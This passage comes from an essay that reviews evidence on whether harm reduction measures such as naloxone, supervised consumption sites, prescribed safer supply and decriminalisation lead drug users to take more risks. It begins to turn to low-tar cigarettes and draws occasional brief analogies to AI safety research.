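Economic theory gives some idea of who would change their drug use in response to naloxone. Dowd starts from Becker and Murphy's (1988) rational addiction model, in which people weigh the pleasure of a drug against its present and future drawbacks, and past use makes each further dose more attractive. Naloxone reduces one of those drawbacks, the risk of death. Long-term users are probably drawn to the drug strongly enough to take it with or without naloxone, but the lower risk might sway someone with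 little experience. People who care more about the future should also respond more, since they have more to lose by dying. Most studies of individuals recruit experienced users, who are the least likely to change their behaviour if this reasoning is right.

### Drug users before and after training

The most careful study of individuals is *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* (Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues, 2023, *JAMA Network Open*). It used a Melbourne cohort of people who inject drugs and give an interview about once a year. The comparison rests on 189 of the cohort's 1,328 members, who gave 933 interviews, some before and some after they received naloxone and training in how to use it.

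Participants reported an average of 10.0 injections a week before training and 12.9 after it, a difference of 29%. Most of this difference disappears when the researchers compare each person only with their own earlier answers, which gives a ratio of 1.04. After adjustment for income, housing, recent treatment and several other factors, the ratio is 0.91, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 1.20. Opioid injections, sedative use and the share of time people used drugs alone also did not change significantly.

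The interval is more informative than the estimate because it ranges from a 31% fall in injecting to a 20% rise. A 20% rise would cancel the benefit only if naloxone prevented fewer than about one in six of the deaths that injecting causes. The study is therefore good evidence against full compensation if naloxone is very effective, and weaker evidence if it is only slightly effective. The analysis adjusted for recent overdose, which could hide an effect because riskier use would itself lead to overdoses. This probably hides little, since the unadjusted ratio is very close to 1.

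The study's data have larger gaps. The researchers had no data on the strength or size of each dose, so a person who injected as often as before but took more each time would show no change. They counted injections in the seven days before an interview, which could come months after the training, so they could easily miss a short period of riskier use. The analysis also included only people who returned for an interview after training, which leaves out anyone who took more risks and died before then.

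Earlier studies support the same conclusion, but their evidence is weaker. Tse and colleagues reviewed them in 2022 and, according to Colledge-Frisby and colleagues, found five studies of heroin use after people received naloxone. None found an increase, and some found a small decrease. Few controlled for other influences, and most counted the days on which people used heroin, which cannot show an increase among people who already use it every day. In one of the five, average injecting days per month went from 6.8 to 6.6, but nobody tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

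Interviews help explain why people might not take more risks when naloxone is available. In *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd* (2021), Lai, Goldfine and colleagues interviewed ten patients with a history of opioid use at an emergency department in Massachusetts. Eight had been through a reversal, and all eight described a violent physical reaction they wanted to avoid in future. One called it the worst pain he had ever felt. All ten denied using more because naloxone was available, and some said they used less so that nobody would have to give it to them. They did think other people might take bigger doses. One woman said she had used again straight after a reversal to relieve the withdrawal, so naloxone can lead to extra use for reasons unrelated to feeling safe.

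Ten people, most of whom had already been treated for addiction, cannot represent all drug users, and a patient has good reason to give a hospital researcher a respectable answer. Dowd cites a 2018 interview study by Heavey and colleagues in which some users instead described naloxone as "a safety net" and "an excuse just to be more dangerous". In an earlier survey of 82 people in San Francisco, 35% thought they might feel comfortable using more heroin if they had naloxone. Sally Satel, a psychiatrist at the American Enterprise Institute, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) that patients occasionally described it as a kind of insurance. Some people clearly feel safer with naloxone nearby, but researchers have not found that this feeling makes the average user inject more often. They know much less about its effect on dose.

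### State naloxone laws

In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, Doleac and Mukherjee (2018) looked for effects beyond existing users by comparing American cities before and after their states passed naloxone access laws. They had no local records of who held naloxone, so they used the dates on which states allowed third-party prescriptions, which go to someone other than the person at risk, or standing orders, which let pharmacies supply naloxone to any resident. Their method is similar to the difference-in-differences approach Packham used to study needle exchange.

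| Outcome | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Google searches for "naloxone" | +7% |
| Google searches for "drug rehab" | −1.4% |
| Arrests for opioid possession | +17% |
| Arrests for opioid sales | +27% |
| Opioid-related emergency visits | +15% |
| Opioid-related theft | +30% |
| Opioid deaths, all regions | No effect on average |
| Opioid deaths, Midwest | +14% |
| Fentanyl deaths, Midwest | +84% |

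Doleac and Mukherjee offer two explanations: risk compensation, and the fact that naloxone saves people who then go on using drugs. If a friend revives a man in January and he overdoses again in June, he adds an emergency visit because he is still alive. His second overdose raises the amount of use in the harm formula, but it would be strange to count it against naloxone. The two economists say they cannot separate these effects in their estimates.

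They interpret the results to mean that each use became less dangerous, but the number or strength of uses rose enough to cancel the gain. If emergency visits tracked drug use exactly, a 15% rise in visits would fully offset a 13% cut in the risk of death per use, and the Midwest would have more than a full offset. This interpretation assumes that the laws made each use less dangerous. If a law put little naloxone where people overdose, flat deaths would show only that the law did little.

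The rise in emergency visits has other possible explanations. According to Jan Greene, a health care writer, critics pointed out that people who receive naloxone are supposed to go to hospital afterwards, and that the expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, increased emergency visits in the same period. Doleac and Mukherjee controlled for Medicaid expansion in their working paper and stood by their conclusions after reanalysing parts of the data.

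Saved lives alone could not explain the pattern Doleac and Mukherjee found. As a rough guide, Dowd's figures for six counties around Philadelphia and Pittsburgh show 7,737 opioid overdose deaths and 15,835 emergency visits for opioid overdose over three years. At that ratio, if a 15% rise in visits consisted entirely of people saved by naloxone, deaths would have fallen by about 31%, but Doleac and Mukherjee found no average fall. The critics' better argument is that some people who would have survived at home now go to hospital because a trained bystander calls an ambulance. Such visits could rise without any change in drug use or deaths.

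Other researchers who studied the same kind of law with the same national death records found that deaths fell. In *With a Little Help from My Friends*, Rees, Sabia and colleagues linked naloxone access laws to a 9% to 11% reduction in opioid deaths between 1999 and 2014, and found no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers. They did not report on heroin in the same way, though it is the more relevant drug for overdoses. Abouk and colleagues (2019) found fewer deaths where pharmacists could dispense naloxone on their own authority, though Dowd notes that they also found more emergency visits. A working antidote would produce both results even if nobody changed their habits.

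### Why the law studies disagree

Dowd combined the estimates from seven law studies, including the three above. A ratio below 1 means fewer opioid deaths under the laws.

| Type of law | Estimates | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Broadest estimate from each study | 7 | 0.91 (0.77–1.04) |
| Legal protection for prescribers and dispensers | 4 | 0.85 (0.75–0.96) |
| Easier distribution, such as standing orders | 8 | 0.91 (0.81–1.02) |
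| Legal protection for laypeople who hold or give naloxone | 4 | 1.00 (0.82–1.18) |

The average estimate points towards fewer deaths, but only the laws that protect professionals have a statistically significant effect. Dowd thinks this makes sense, because studies in Pennsylvania, Georgia and California found many pharmacies unwilling to dispense naloxone without an individual prescription even where a standing order allowed it, possibly because pharmacists feared lawsuits.

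These averages deserve less confidence than those from a normal meta-analysis. Each medical trial in a pooled analysis adds new patients, but the seven law studies all used death records from the same federal source and largely the same laws, so pooling them adds much less information than the intervals imply. States also tended to pass several provisions together, which is why Doleac and Mukherjee declined to estimate separate effects for each type. Other provisions passed at the same time could account for part of the 15% reduction attributed to professional protection.

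The studies also differ in how they date the laws. Abouk and colleagues disagree with Doleac and Mukherjee by more than a year about when standing orders began in Illinois and Kentucky. *When effects cannot be estimated* (2021) counts a state as having a naloxone law in a given year if any of four provisions was in force for most of that year. A state whose law took effect in September would therefore count as having no law until the following January, and errors of a few months matter when drug deaths are rising quickly.

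Fentanyl makes the timing problem worse. Rees and colleagues' data ended in 2014, before most states had passed their laws. Doleac and Mukherjee's ran to 2015, which let them include more states, and they argue that this and their monthly local data make their estimates more precise. But their data covered many of the laws only briefly, while fentanyl was spreading. Overdoses involving fentanyl often need more naloxone, and the doubt about where needle exchanges opened also applies to when states passed these laws. The 84% rise in fentanyl deaths in the Midwest could mean that naloxone encouraged people to use stronger drugs, or that fentanyl arrived there at about the same time as the laws. Doleac and Mukherjee found no apparent effect of the laws on deaths from suicide, heart disease or road accidents. This helps rule out general despair or bad health as the cause, but a change in the drug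 supply would not show up in those deaths.

A law can also take effect without much naloxone reaching drug users. Leana Wen, Baltimore's health commissioner, objected in CNBC's *A controversial study suggests anti-overdose med naloxone increases reckless opioid use* (2018) that the economists assumed people had easy access to naloxone as soon as a law passed. Programmes that distribute naloxone with training existed in only 8% of counties by 2014, according to Dowd, and pharmacies dispensed more of it to older people, who die of overdoses at much lower rates.

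One of Doleac and Mukherjee's two numerical examples of laws that made a difference comes from Baltimore. The city's programme gave out an average of 508 kits a year from 2010 to 2014, then 2,515 in 2015 and 9,339 in 2016, after Maryland widened access in October 2015. But nearly all of that increase came at or after the end of the period they studied. Wen's objection would explain the flat death rate, but it also makes the other results harder to believe, because a law that supplied little naloxone is unlikely to have raised opioid theft by 30%.

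Two recent studies add to the case against risk compensation. Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, argues that the origin of the Google search data cannot be verified, that the law dates are wrong and that the statistical tests are invalid. He re-estimated the effect on emergency admissions with a triple difference, which adds another comparison to difference-in-differences to help remove trends the law did not cause, and found no increase. His paper is a serious challenge to the most direct evidence of riskier use. But a result about emergency admissions cannot support his wider conclusion that the idea of moral hazard from naloxone has no empirical support.

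The other study, which has data from the worst fentanyl years, is by Doonan and colleagues (2025) and is summarised in the Recovery Research Institute's *Effects of policies intended to reduce opioid overdose*. It covered 1,485 counties from 2013 to 2020. Counties in states with more harm reduction laws had a 16% lower risk of opioid overdose death the following year. The reduction appeared only among White people. The study scored states on naloxone access laws together with Good Samaritan laws, which protect people who call for help, and the absence of laws that treat supplying a fatal dose as homicide. It therefore supports the policies as a group but does not show how much naloxone contributed.

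### Handing out naloxone directly

Distribution studies avoid some of these problems because researchers know that people received the drug. Walley and colleagues (2013) followed 19 Massachusetts communities that offered overdose education with naloxone kits between 2002 and 2009. Dowd reports that 2,912 people took part and 212 described at least one rescue attempt, with a success rate of 98%. Communities in the programme had lower opioid death rates than those outside it, and emergency visits and hospital admissions did not change. Deaths fell more where more people had enrolled, which makes coincidence less likely.

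The programme reached people at risk of overdosing or witnessing an overdose. About 69% of participants were using drugs, 34% had overdosed and 74% had seen somebody else overdose. They also received training in how to avoid an overdose, so the result reflects the combined effect of naloxone and education. It also predates the widespread presence of fentanyl.

Kerensky and Walley cite two more studies in the same direction. Overdose deaths among people leaving prison in Scotland fell after the prisons began to supply naloxone, though that study had no control group. In a 2016 trial, clinics prescribed naloxone to patients who took opioids for chronic pain. Emergency visits related to opioids fell, and the patients' prescribed opioid dose did not change overall. This is one of the few results that concern dose, although it covers only what doctors prescribed. (Walley is a co-author of the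 review and led the Massachusetts study that it relies on.)

Pennsylvania provides the closest thing to a test of naloxone alone. On 13 December 2018 the state gave away 6,105 kits at 85 places to anyone who asked, without taking names. In September 2019 it gave away nearly 6,800 more at 95 places. Dowd compared neighbourhoods around Philadelphia and Pittsburgh within three kilometres of a giveaway with those three to ten kilometres away, leaving out any near a permanent source of free naloxone.

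In the first three months after the 2018 giveaway, overdose deaths near the sites fell by 41% relative to the comparison areas. After the 2019 giveaway they rose by 27% over six months, just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. Dowd combined the two events and found no significant effect.

Dowd attributes the difference mainly to the drug supply. Xylazine, an animal tranquilliser that slows breathing and is not reversed by naloxone, was found in 18% of Philadelphia's heroin and fentanyl overdose deaths in 2018 and in 31% in 2019. Average naloxone doses also rose between the two events, which suggests that the opioids were getting stronger. Dowd adds that people who felt safe with naloxone may have become more willing to seek out drugs mixed with xylazine. This would be a particularly dangerous form of risk compensation, because naloxone doesn't work against xylazine.

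The explanation is plausible, but both estimates look too large. The first giveaway handed out about 72 kits per site, mostly to ordinary residents. In Massachusetts, only about one in 14 participants had reported a rescue attempt, although most participants used drugs. It seems unlikely that so few kits could cut nearby deaths by two-fifths within three months, or that a similar number could raise them by a quarter a few months later. Chance probably accounts for much of both results.

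Dowd also simulated regular giveaways and found that one every three months would be cost-effective. That conclusion was sensitive to how far naloxone raises overdose risk, especially among people who have never had an overdose. The addiction model suggests that these people are the most likely to change their behaviour, and researchers have hardly studied them.

A randomised trial would avoid most of the doubts about timing and selection. The HEALing Communities trial randomised whole communities in four American states to test a package of naloxone distribution, addiction medication and safer prescribing. The package did not produce a statistically significant fall in overdose deaths. The trial could not isolate the effect of naloxone because every community in the programme received the whole package.

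### Economists against public-health researchers

The argument over Doleac and Mukherjee's working paper went well beyond naloxone, to how economists publicise research. On a website for ambulance crews, Marino, Fullgraf and Escajeda objected that the economists had publicised their findings on Twitter before peer review, and warned of disastrous consequences for emergency services. Economists routinely circulate working papers, but these critics feared that officials would act on the headline. They had some reason to, since Maine's governor, Paul LePage, had vetoed naloxone access and Good Samaritan bills, saying that they would encourage drug use, according to a Cato Institute brief by Rees and co-authors.

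Doleac and Mukherjee did not recommend restricting naloxone. They wrote that their findings "do not necessarily imply" that anyone should stop supplying it, and that public health officials should prepare for the behavioural effects. They found larger increases in deaths where there were fewer treatment facilities, which supports spending more on treatment. The Incidental Economist's *Should Doctors Use Naloxone Even If It Doesn't Save Lives?* argued that risk compensation might matter to a legislator, but that a doctor with a dying patient should not weigh it. The peer-reviewed article, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2022), dropped "moral hazard" from the title. It kept the findings on visits, theft and deaths, and its abstract now said that naloxone has "a clear and important role in harm reduction".

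The dispute is partly about what counts as good evidence. Public-health researchers trust studies of people who received naloxone, and they cite withdrawal as the reason those people would not take more risks. Economists distrust self-reports and want to see changes in deaths, arrests and hospital visits across whole populations. Each side is right about the other's weakness, since an interviewer in Melbourne cannot observe a teenager who tries heroin because a friend carries naloxone, and an economist who knows only when naloxone laws took effect cannot tell whether anyone in a city carried the drug.

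Researchers also disagree about whether drug users respond to incentives as other people do. *America's syringe exchanges might be killing drug users* (2025), a news article, reports that Don Des Jarlais of New York University thinks they do not, and that risk compensation is therefore inconceivable. Doleac and Mukherjee had already cited evidence against this view. Drinkers cut back when alcohol taxes rise, and heroin users in Australia used less for a long time after a shortage pushed up the price. The view also conflicts with the public-health argument that users avoid large doses because they dread withdrawal. If they do, they respond to incentives, and a lower risk of death could affect them too. Studies would have to measure whether it does, and by how much.

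The quarrel has probably made the evidence worse. The same article reports that Doleac found the reaction so miserable that she decided never to write another health paper, and that Susan Sherman of Johns Hopkins University doubts new evidence of net harm would persuade her to disregard the earlier research. Sherman's position is reasonable if the new evidence is one study with doubtful dates, but less so where the earlier research followed only existing clients.

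### What the evidence supports

Defenders of harm reduction often say that it rarely increases risky behaviour. For naloxone, the evidence best supports a narrower claim, that experienced users who accept training do not, on average, inject noticeably more often afterwards. There is little evidence about the size and strength of doses, and almost none about people who might start using opioids, so researchers have not shown that naloxone has no effect on drug use.

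The evidence is better for the separate claim that naloxone does not increase deaths, because death records cover everyone and include the effects of any change in dose. Most studies of naloxone laws found fewer deaths or no clear change, and the study of the Massachusetts programme found fewer. The main contrary results are Doleac and Mukherjee's estimate for the Midwest and Pennsylvania's second giveaway, and changes in the drug supply could explain both. Naloxone probably saves lives on balance, but how many is uncertain. The gain may be small in places with little treatment and a very strong drug supply.

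Deaths can fall while people take more risks, just as HIV infections fell among men who took PrEP. Deaths can also rise without any change in behaviour when a stronger drug arrives. Judged by deaths, naloxone probably meets the third of the five conditions, that use does not rise enough to cancel the gain. But naloxone causes withdrawal, which deters risk-taking, and most safety measures have no such deterrent. When a good safety method stops a company's AI system from doing damage, the company suffers nothing similar, so it has less reason to be careful the next time.

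## Supervised consumption sites and prescribed drugs

Some governments have gone beyond providing needles and naloxone for people who take drugs elsewhere. They have opened places where people may take illegal drugs under supervision, or let doctors prescribe opioids to replace the ones dealers sell. These measures could more plausibly increase drug use, because they give people a safer place to take drugs or supply the drugs themselves.

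### How a supervised site works

Clients of a supervised consumption site, also called an overdose prevention centre, bring drugs they have already bought. In most countries the sites look like community clinics with booths, according to *Study assessing the effectiveness of overdose prevention centers through evaluation research (SAFER)*, the plan for an American evaluation. Staff supply sterile equipment, sometimes check the drugs, and intervene when a client overdoses. They also connect clients with treatment and housing services. Gariépy, Prowse and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality*, counted 16 countries with such sites in 2022. Authorities publicly recognise only three sites in the United States, two in New York and one in Providence, according to *Overdose Prevention Centers and Neighborhood Commercial Activity in New York City*.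 Some states have blocked sites from opening, as McKenna (2025) describes in *Messages Underpinning Backlash to U.S. Harm Reduction Policy*.

A naloxone kit is useless to someone who overdoses alone, and supervised consumption sites solve this problem by having staff in the room. Their presence matters more with fentanyl because its overdoses come on so quickly. *First 2 Months of Operation at First Publicly Recognized Overdose Prevention Centers* (Harocopos, Gibson and colleagues, 2022) reports that fentanyl and related drugs were present in 77% of New York City's overdose deaths in 2020.

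Canada's federally approved sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses between 2017 and 2024 and reported no deaths on the premises. Not all of these overdoses would have been fatal without the sites, since many people survive an overdose without help. If all of them had been, the national toll of about 47,000 opioid deaths between January 2016 and March 2024 would have more than doubled. Some clients may also take a larger dose than they would at home because staff are watching, and a count of overdoses treated cannot measure this form of risk compensation.

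### Deaths around the sites

Insite opened in Vancouver's Downtown Eastside in 2003 and was the first legal site in North America. In a single observational study, fatal overdoses within 500 metres of it fell by 35% after it opened, with no clear fall further away. *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons*, a review of earlier reviews, rated the certainty of the evidence on supervised sites as very low to low. The same review reports that deaths near Sydney's site dropped from an average of four a month to one, but Gariépy and colleagues say local overdose mortality there did not change. A heroin shortage began in Australia at about the time the Sydney site opened in 2001, so deaths were falling elsewhere too, which may explain the disagreement.

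Both sites opened long before fentanyl became common. Gariépy and colleagues searched for studies published since 2016 and found six, all from Canada. The table shows results from four of them. A synthetic control is a weighted mix of places without a site, built to resemble the place that has one.

| Place and period | Comparison | Change in overdose deaths (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2015–2017 | Matched health areas without sites | −0.08 per 100,000 a month (−0.23 to 0.09) |
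| Ontario, 2014–2021 | Synthetic control | None detected |
| Edmonton, 2013–2019 | Before and after only | −5.9 a month (−8.9 to −2.9) |
| Calgary, 2013–2019 | Before and after only | −1.7 a month (−4.5 to 0.9) |
| Red Deer, 2013–2019 | Before and after only | −0.1 a month (−0.5 to 0.3) |
| Toronto, within 500 m of a site, 2017 and 2019 | Before and after only | −67% (significant) |
| Toronto, further away, 2017 and 2019 | Before and after only | −24% (not significant) |

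The two studies with control groups found no province-wide effect, and the large falls in deaths come from studies that had no control group. Toronto's figures compare three months of 2017 with the same three months of 2019. If the city put its sites where deaths had recently peaked, deaths there would probably have fallen even without the sites.

The provincial studies, however, could easily have missed a local benefit. A site helps people who live near it, but Ontario's health units range from 630 to more than 266,000 square kilometres. *Evaluating the population-level effects of overdose prevention sites and supervised consumption sites* (Panagiotoglou, 2022), the British Columbia study, covered 25 sites in 14 health areas but had to leave out the Downtown Eastside, where deaths were highest, because no comparable area existed. It did find fewer reported overdoses, ambulance attendances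 and emergency visits in the areas it could match.

Most drug use also happens outside the sites. *Insite*, a 2006 commentary by supporters of the Vancouver site, reports 15,000 to 20,000 visits a month from more than 7,200 registered clients, or fewer than three visits each. A person who injects once a day does so about 30 times a month, so the site would supervise fewer than one in ten of the injections. Even if it made those injections perfectly safe, the clients' total harm would fall by less than 10%. *The Nation's First Publicly Recognized Overdose Prevention Centers* reports a similarly modest estimate from New York's health department, that four sites could prevent up to 130 overdose deaths a year, about 6% of the city's total for 2020.

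Researchers can avoid this dilution by following individuals. *Supervised injection facility use and all-cause mortality among people who inject drugs* (Kennedy, Hayashi and colleagues, 2019) surveyed members of two Vancouver cohorts every six months between 2006 and 2017, and found that frequent users of supervised injecting were less likely to die of any cause. People who use such services tend to be at higher risk to begin with, as the Canadian needle exchange cohorts showed, so the study probably understated the benefit.

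Alberta's closure of the Red Deer site on 31 March 2025 provides another kind of test. *Healthcare utilization and mortality after overdose prevention site closure*, whose abstract an Australian anti-drug group has republished, found no increase in mortality. This fits the table, which shows no visible difference after the site opened. Few people die of overdoses in one small city in a few months, so the study could not have detected a modest effect.

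### Crime and drug use

OnPoint NYC began supervising drug use at two of its syringe programmes in New York on 30 November 2021. *Overdose Prevention Centers, Crime, and Disorder in New York City* (Chalfin, del Pozo and Mitre-Becerril, 2023) compared the areas around these sites with the areas around 17 syringe programmes that did not supervise drug use, and found no significant increase in recorded crime or emergency calls. Police drug enforcement near the two sites fell sharply, in line with the city's promise that clients could use them without interference, so drug arrests are a poor guide to whether dealing or drug use increased nearby. Emergency calls come largely from the public, so they are better evidence that disorder did not get worse.

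Evaluations of Insite, in Vancouver, were also favourable. *Estimated Drug Overdose Deaths Averted* lists less public injecting, less syringe sharing and more people entering treatment among the findings.

The evidence on whether supervised sites increase drug use is thinner than most summaries imply. OHTN (2024), a Canadian HIV research network, tabulated reviews of the sites, and one of those reviews reports no significant increase in drug use. Another, by Levengood and colleagues (2021), covers 22 studies, but 16 of them concern the same site in Vancouver. As with needle exchange, the studies followed people who already injected, so they cannot show whether a site draws in people who did not. It probably draws in few, since they would have to buy the drug and then take it in front of a nurse.

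### The retracted meta-analysis

*The impact of medically supervised injection centres on drug-related harms* (May, Bennett and Holloway, *International Journal of Drug Policy*, 2018) seemed to show that supervised sites achieved very little. The meta-analysis pooled eight studies, each with a control group and measurements from before and after a site opened. Pooling them on the assumption that every study estimates the same effect gave a small benefit, but allowing the effect to differ between studies gave none.

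The paper mistakenly combined overdose deaths, drug-related crime, equipment sharing and problematic heroin use into a single measure. If a site cut sharing by 30% and left crime unchanged, an average effect of 15% would be wrong for both. The journal received two critical reviews after publication and commissioned independent assessments. May and colleagues accepted that they should not have combined the outcomes and agreed to withdraw the paper. The retraction notice attributed the mistake to "honest human error". The journal acknowledged that its peer reviewers had missed the problem.

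No corrected version seems to have followed. The original paper also analysed each outcome separately, without relying on the combined measure. Those analyses found less drug-related crime, no effect on overdose deaths or equipment sharing, and more problematic heroin use or injecting. This last result is one of the few on supervised sites that suggest risk compensation, but it deserves little weight because it rests on at most eight studies and comes from a paper the journal has withdrawn. The retraction removed some evidence against supervised sites but added none in their favour. Levengood and colleagues later declined to pool their 22 studies because the studies measured outcomes too inconsistently.

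### Safer supply in British Columbia

In March 2020 British Columbia began to let doctors and nurse practitioners prescribe opioids to people at risk from the illegal supply. Most patients received tablets of hydromorphone, a strong painkiller. They could receive up to 14 a day, and the prescriber decided whether they had to take them in front of staff. The province first meant the policy to help people isolate during the pandemic, then extended it beyond the pandemic response in July 2021. The argument for the policy is that illegal fentanyl of unknown strength causes most overdose deaths, so a drug of known strength should reduce the harm per use.

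In *Effect of Risk Mitigation Guidance for opioid and stimulant dispensations on mortality*, Slaunwhite, Min and colleagues (2024) used linked health records to study 5,356 people who received these opioids before September 2021. They matched each one to a person with opioid use disorder who had not received them but was similar in housing, past overdoses, addiction treatment and many other variables. They estimated how receiving the drugs in one week changed the risk of death or an emergency in the next. The ratios compare the risk after weeks with the drugs to the risk after weeks without them.

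| Outcome in the following week | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.39 (0.25–0.60) |
| Death from overdose | 0.45 (0.27–0.75) |
| Death from any cause, after four or more days' supply | 0.09 (0.04–0.21) |
| Emergency or hospital visit for overdose | 1.09 (0.93–1.27) |

The fall in deaths is perhaps too large for the drugs alone to explain. In the week after receiving them, 19 people died of an overdose and five of other causes, over about 90,000 person-weeks. In the comparison weeks, about 70 people died of other causes over about 311,000 person-weeks, a rate four times as high. Hydromorphone doesn't prevent cancer or heart disease, but Slaunwhite and colleagues suggest that the medical care that came with the prescriptions may have helped. People who manage to collect a prescription on most days may also be healthier or more settled in ways that were not recorded,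 which would exaggerate the effect on overdose deaths too. Overdose visits did not fall, which is odd because replacing fentanyl with a drug of known strength ought to prevent non-fatal overdoses as well.

In *British Columbia's Safer Opioid Supply Policy and Opioid Outcomes*, Nguyen, Mital and colleagues (2024) used difference-in-differences to compare all of British Columbia with Manitoba and Saskatchewan from 2016 to early 2022. Hospital admissions for opioid poisoning rose by 3.2 per 100,000 people per quarter relative to the other two provinces, a reported 63% increase. (The article gives the earlier rate as 5.7, which would make the increase 56%, but their later paper gives 5.03, which fits the 63%.) Deaths rose by an estimated 1.6 per 100,000, with an interval from −1.3 to 4.5. Since the earlier death rate was 4.5 per 100,000, that interval ranges from a 29% fall to a doubling.

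A follow-up, *Safer Opioid Supply, Subsequent Drug Decriminalization, and Opioid Overdoses* (Nguyen, Mital and colleagues, 2025), extended the data to the end of 2023 and built a synthetic control from six provinces. The estimated rise in admissions was smaller, at 1.66 per 100,000 (33%), or about 93 extra admissions a quarter. Deaths again did not change significantly. The estimate depends on the comparison group, since a synthetic control from six provinces had already reduced the rise from 3.2 to 2.0 in the first paper.

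The two papers share a serious weakness. Only British Columbia adopted the policy, in the month the pandemic took hold, so the estimates could include the effects of anything else that changed there at the time. The researchers controlled for pandemic restrictions, and the rise was slightly larger when they left out the first pandemic year, but they had no data on the illegal drug supply.

The timing of the rise also doesn't fit the policy well. The province's admission rate jumped from 5.03 per 100,000 in late 2019 to 8.73 in the third quarter of 2020, an increase of roughly 200 admissions a quarter. At the average pace that Slaunwhite and colleagues report, only about 2,000 people would have started on prescribed drugs by then. To explain the whole increase, resale would have had to cause one extra admission a quarter for every ten patients within six months of the policy's start, which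 seems too many. A disrupted drug supply probably explains much of the initial jump.

### How recipients can gain while the province loses

The patient study and the provincial studies are compatible. If the policy did cause extra admissions, they were probably mostly among people without a prescription, since overdose visits among recipients did not rise significantly. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that patients sold some of their tablets. A patient might trade hydromorphone for fentanyl, which many users prefer because it is stronger. The person who gets the hydromorphone might be young and have no opioid tolerance, and could overdose even on a pharmaceutical product. A larger market might also attract more people by making drugs easier to find.

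The harm formula can be extended to cover this. Let s be the share of drug users who receive a measure, r the cut in their risk and g the rise in everyone else's risk. If both groups started with the same risk, total harm stays the same when s × r = (1 − s) × g, that is, when

g = s × r / (1 − s)

Slaunwhite and colleagues found that 7.6% of people with a diagnosis of opioid use disorder received the drugs, and that receiving them cut the risk of a fatal overdose by 55%. If recipients and everyone else started at the same risk, a 4.5% rise in everyone else's risk would cancel the benefit. If recipients started at twice the average risk of everyone else, it would take a rise of about 9%. Either rise is much too small to detect in the provincial data on deaths. With equal starting risks, the benefit to recipients would lower the province's overdose deaths by only about 4%, which would also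 be too small to detect. The policy could therefore have been useful or harmful even though deaths did not change significantly.

Resale could also make the patient study overstate the benefit to recipients. If resold tablets put the comparison group in more danger, recipients would appear safer even if their own risk had not changed. The study cannot rule this out because health records show who collected a prescription but not who took the tablets.

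Nobody knows how many tablets were resold. In June 2023 there were 4,619 patients under the policy, who could have received up to about 65,000 tablets a day if all of them had been on the maximum dose. If they had sold a tenth of that, about 6,500 tablets a day would have reached the illegal market. Nguyen and colleagues cite police in London, Ontario, who said that people were trading prescribed tablets for illicit drugs. Such reports show that resale happens, but they don't show that it put anyone in hospital.

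In their first paper, Nguyen and colleagues recommended that a health professional watch patients take the drug. The province adopted such a rule in 2025, after the period the studies cover. Watching patients should prevent most resale, but it makes the programme less convenient, so fewer people may join or stay.

Resale would also undermine the fourth of the five conditions, that the remaining harm falls mainly on those who choose the activity. Patients would become safer, but some of the risk would move to people outside the programme, as Peltzman thought car safety rules had moved risk from drivers to pedestrians.

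### Decriminalisation

Decriminalisation removes a penalty without making doses safer, so it tests whether the threat of punishment keeps drug use and deaths down. Oregon's Measure 110 replaced criminal penalties for possessing small amounts with a $100 fine from February 2021. As Nguyen and colleagues summarise the research, Spencer (2023) linked the change to a 23% increase in unintentional overdose deaths, but Joshi and colleagues (2023) found no change with more detailed data. Zoorob and colleagues (2024) also found no link after accounting for when fentanyl spread through each state. Fentanyl therefore probably explains the increase that Spencer attributed to the law. Oregon made possession a crime again in 2024, largely because of anger over public drug use and the slow arrival of the treatment that voters had been promised. British Columbia decriminalised possession of up to 2.5 grams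 in January 2023, under a three-year exemption from federal law. Nguyen and colleagues found that opioid admissions were then 58% above their level before either policy, compared with 33% under safer supply alone, but the difference between the two periods was barely significant, and was not significant when they left out Ontario and New Brunswick. People who fear arrest less may also be more willing to go to hospital. The province banned drug use in public places again in 2024, while private possession stayed legal, and the exemption expired in January 2026.

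### From rescue to supply

Supporters often describe harm reduction as a single approach with a single record. McKenna, for example, writes that the evidence does not support the belief that harm reduction enables drug use. That is a fair summary of the research on needle exchange clients and people who carry naloxone. It also roughly fits supervised sites, though much of the evidence on them comes from one city. The claim is untested for prescribed supply, because nobody has measured how many tablets patients sold or who took them. The hospital figures give some reason to doubt it but are too uncertain to refute it.

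Evidence about overdose rescue is therefore less useful for judging a measure the closer that measure comes to supplying the drug. The extent of the state's involvement seems to matter less than whether people want what it provides and can pass it on. People don't take naloxone for pleasure and can't carry a booth out of the building, so a supervised site is closer to naloxone than to safer supply, even though the state allows drug use on the premises. Hydromorphone tablets, which safer supply programs prescribe, are sold on the street. AI safety research includes work of both kinds. A way of shutting down a misbehaving system is useful mainly in an emergency, but every AI company would want a method that also makes the system more reliable, including companies the researchers never meant to help. The record of needles and naloxone is a poor guide to what those companies would do with such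 a method.

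## Low-tar cigarettes

Unlike the people who hand out needles and naloxone, who earn nothing from drug use, cigarette companies profit from smoking. From the 1950s they sold low-tar cigarettes, which looked like one of the largest harm reduction measures ever tried. Researchers had just shown that smoking was linked to lung cancer, and that tobacco tar painted on the backs of mice produced tumours. Many smokers quit, but most were addicted and carried on. A cigarette that delivered less tar ought to have done them less harm. The companies thought so, and so did the US Public Health Service, which concluded in a 1966 review, quoted in *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy*, that lower tar and nicotine would probably make smoking less harmful.

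Over about fifty years, the tar that American cigarettes produced in official tests fell by more than 60%. The main account of how this affected smokers, the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001), usually called Monograph 13, concluded that the evidence did not indicate any benefit to public health.

### How the cigarettes passed the test

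The official test followed a protocol of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. A machine took a two-second, 35 ml puff once a minute until the cigarette burned down to a set length. Industry researchers chose the puff settings arbitrarily in the 1930s, when nearly all cigarettes were unfiltered and about the same size.

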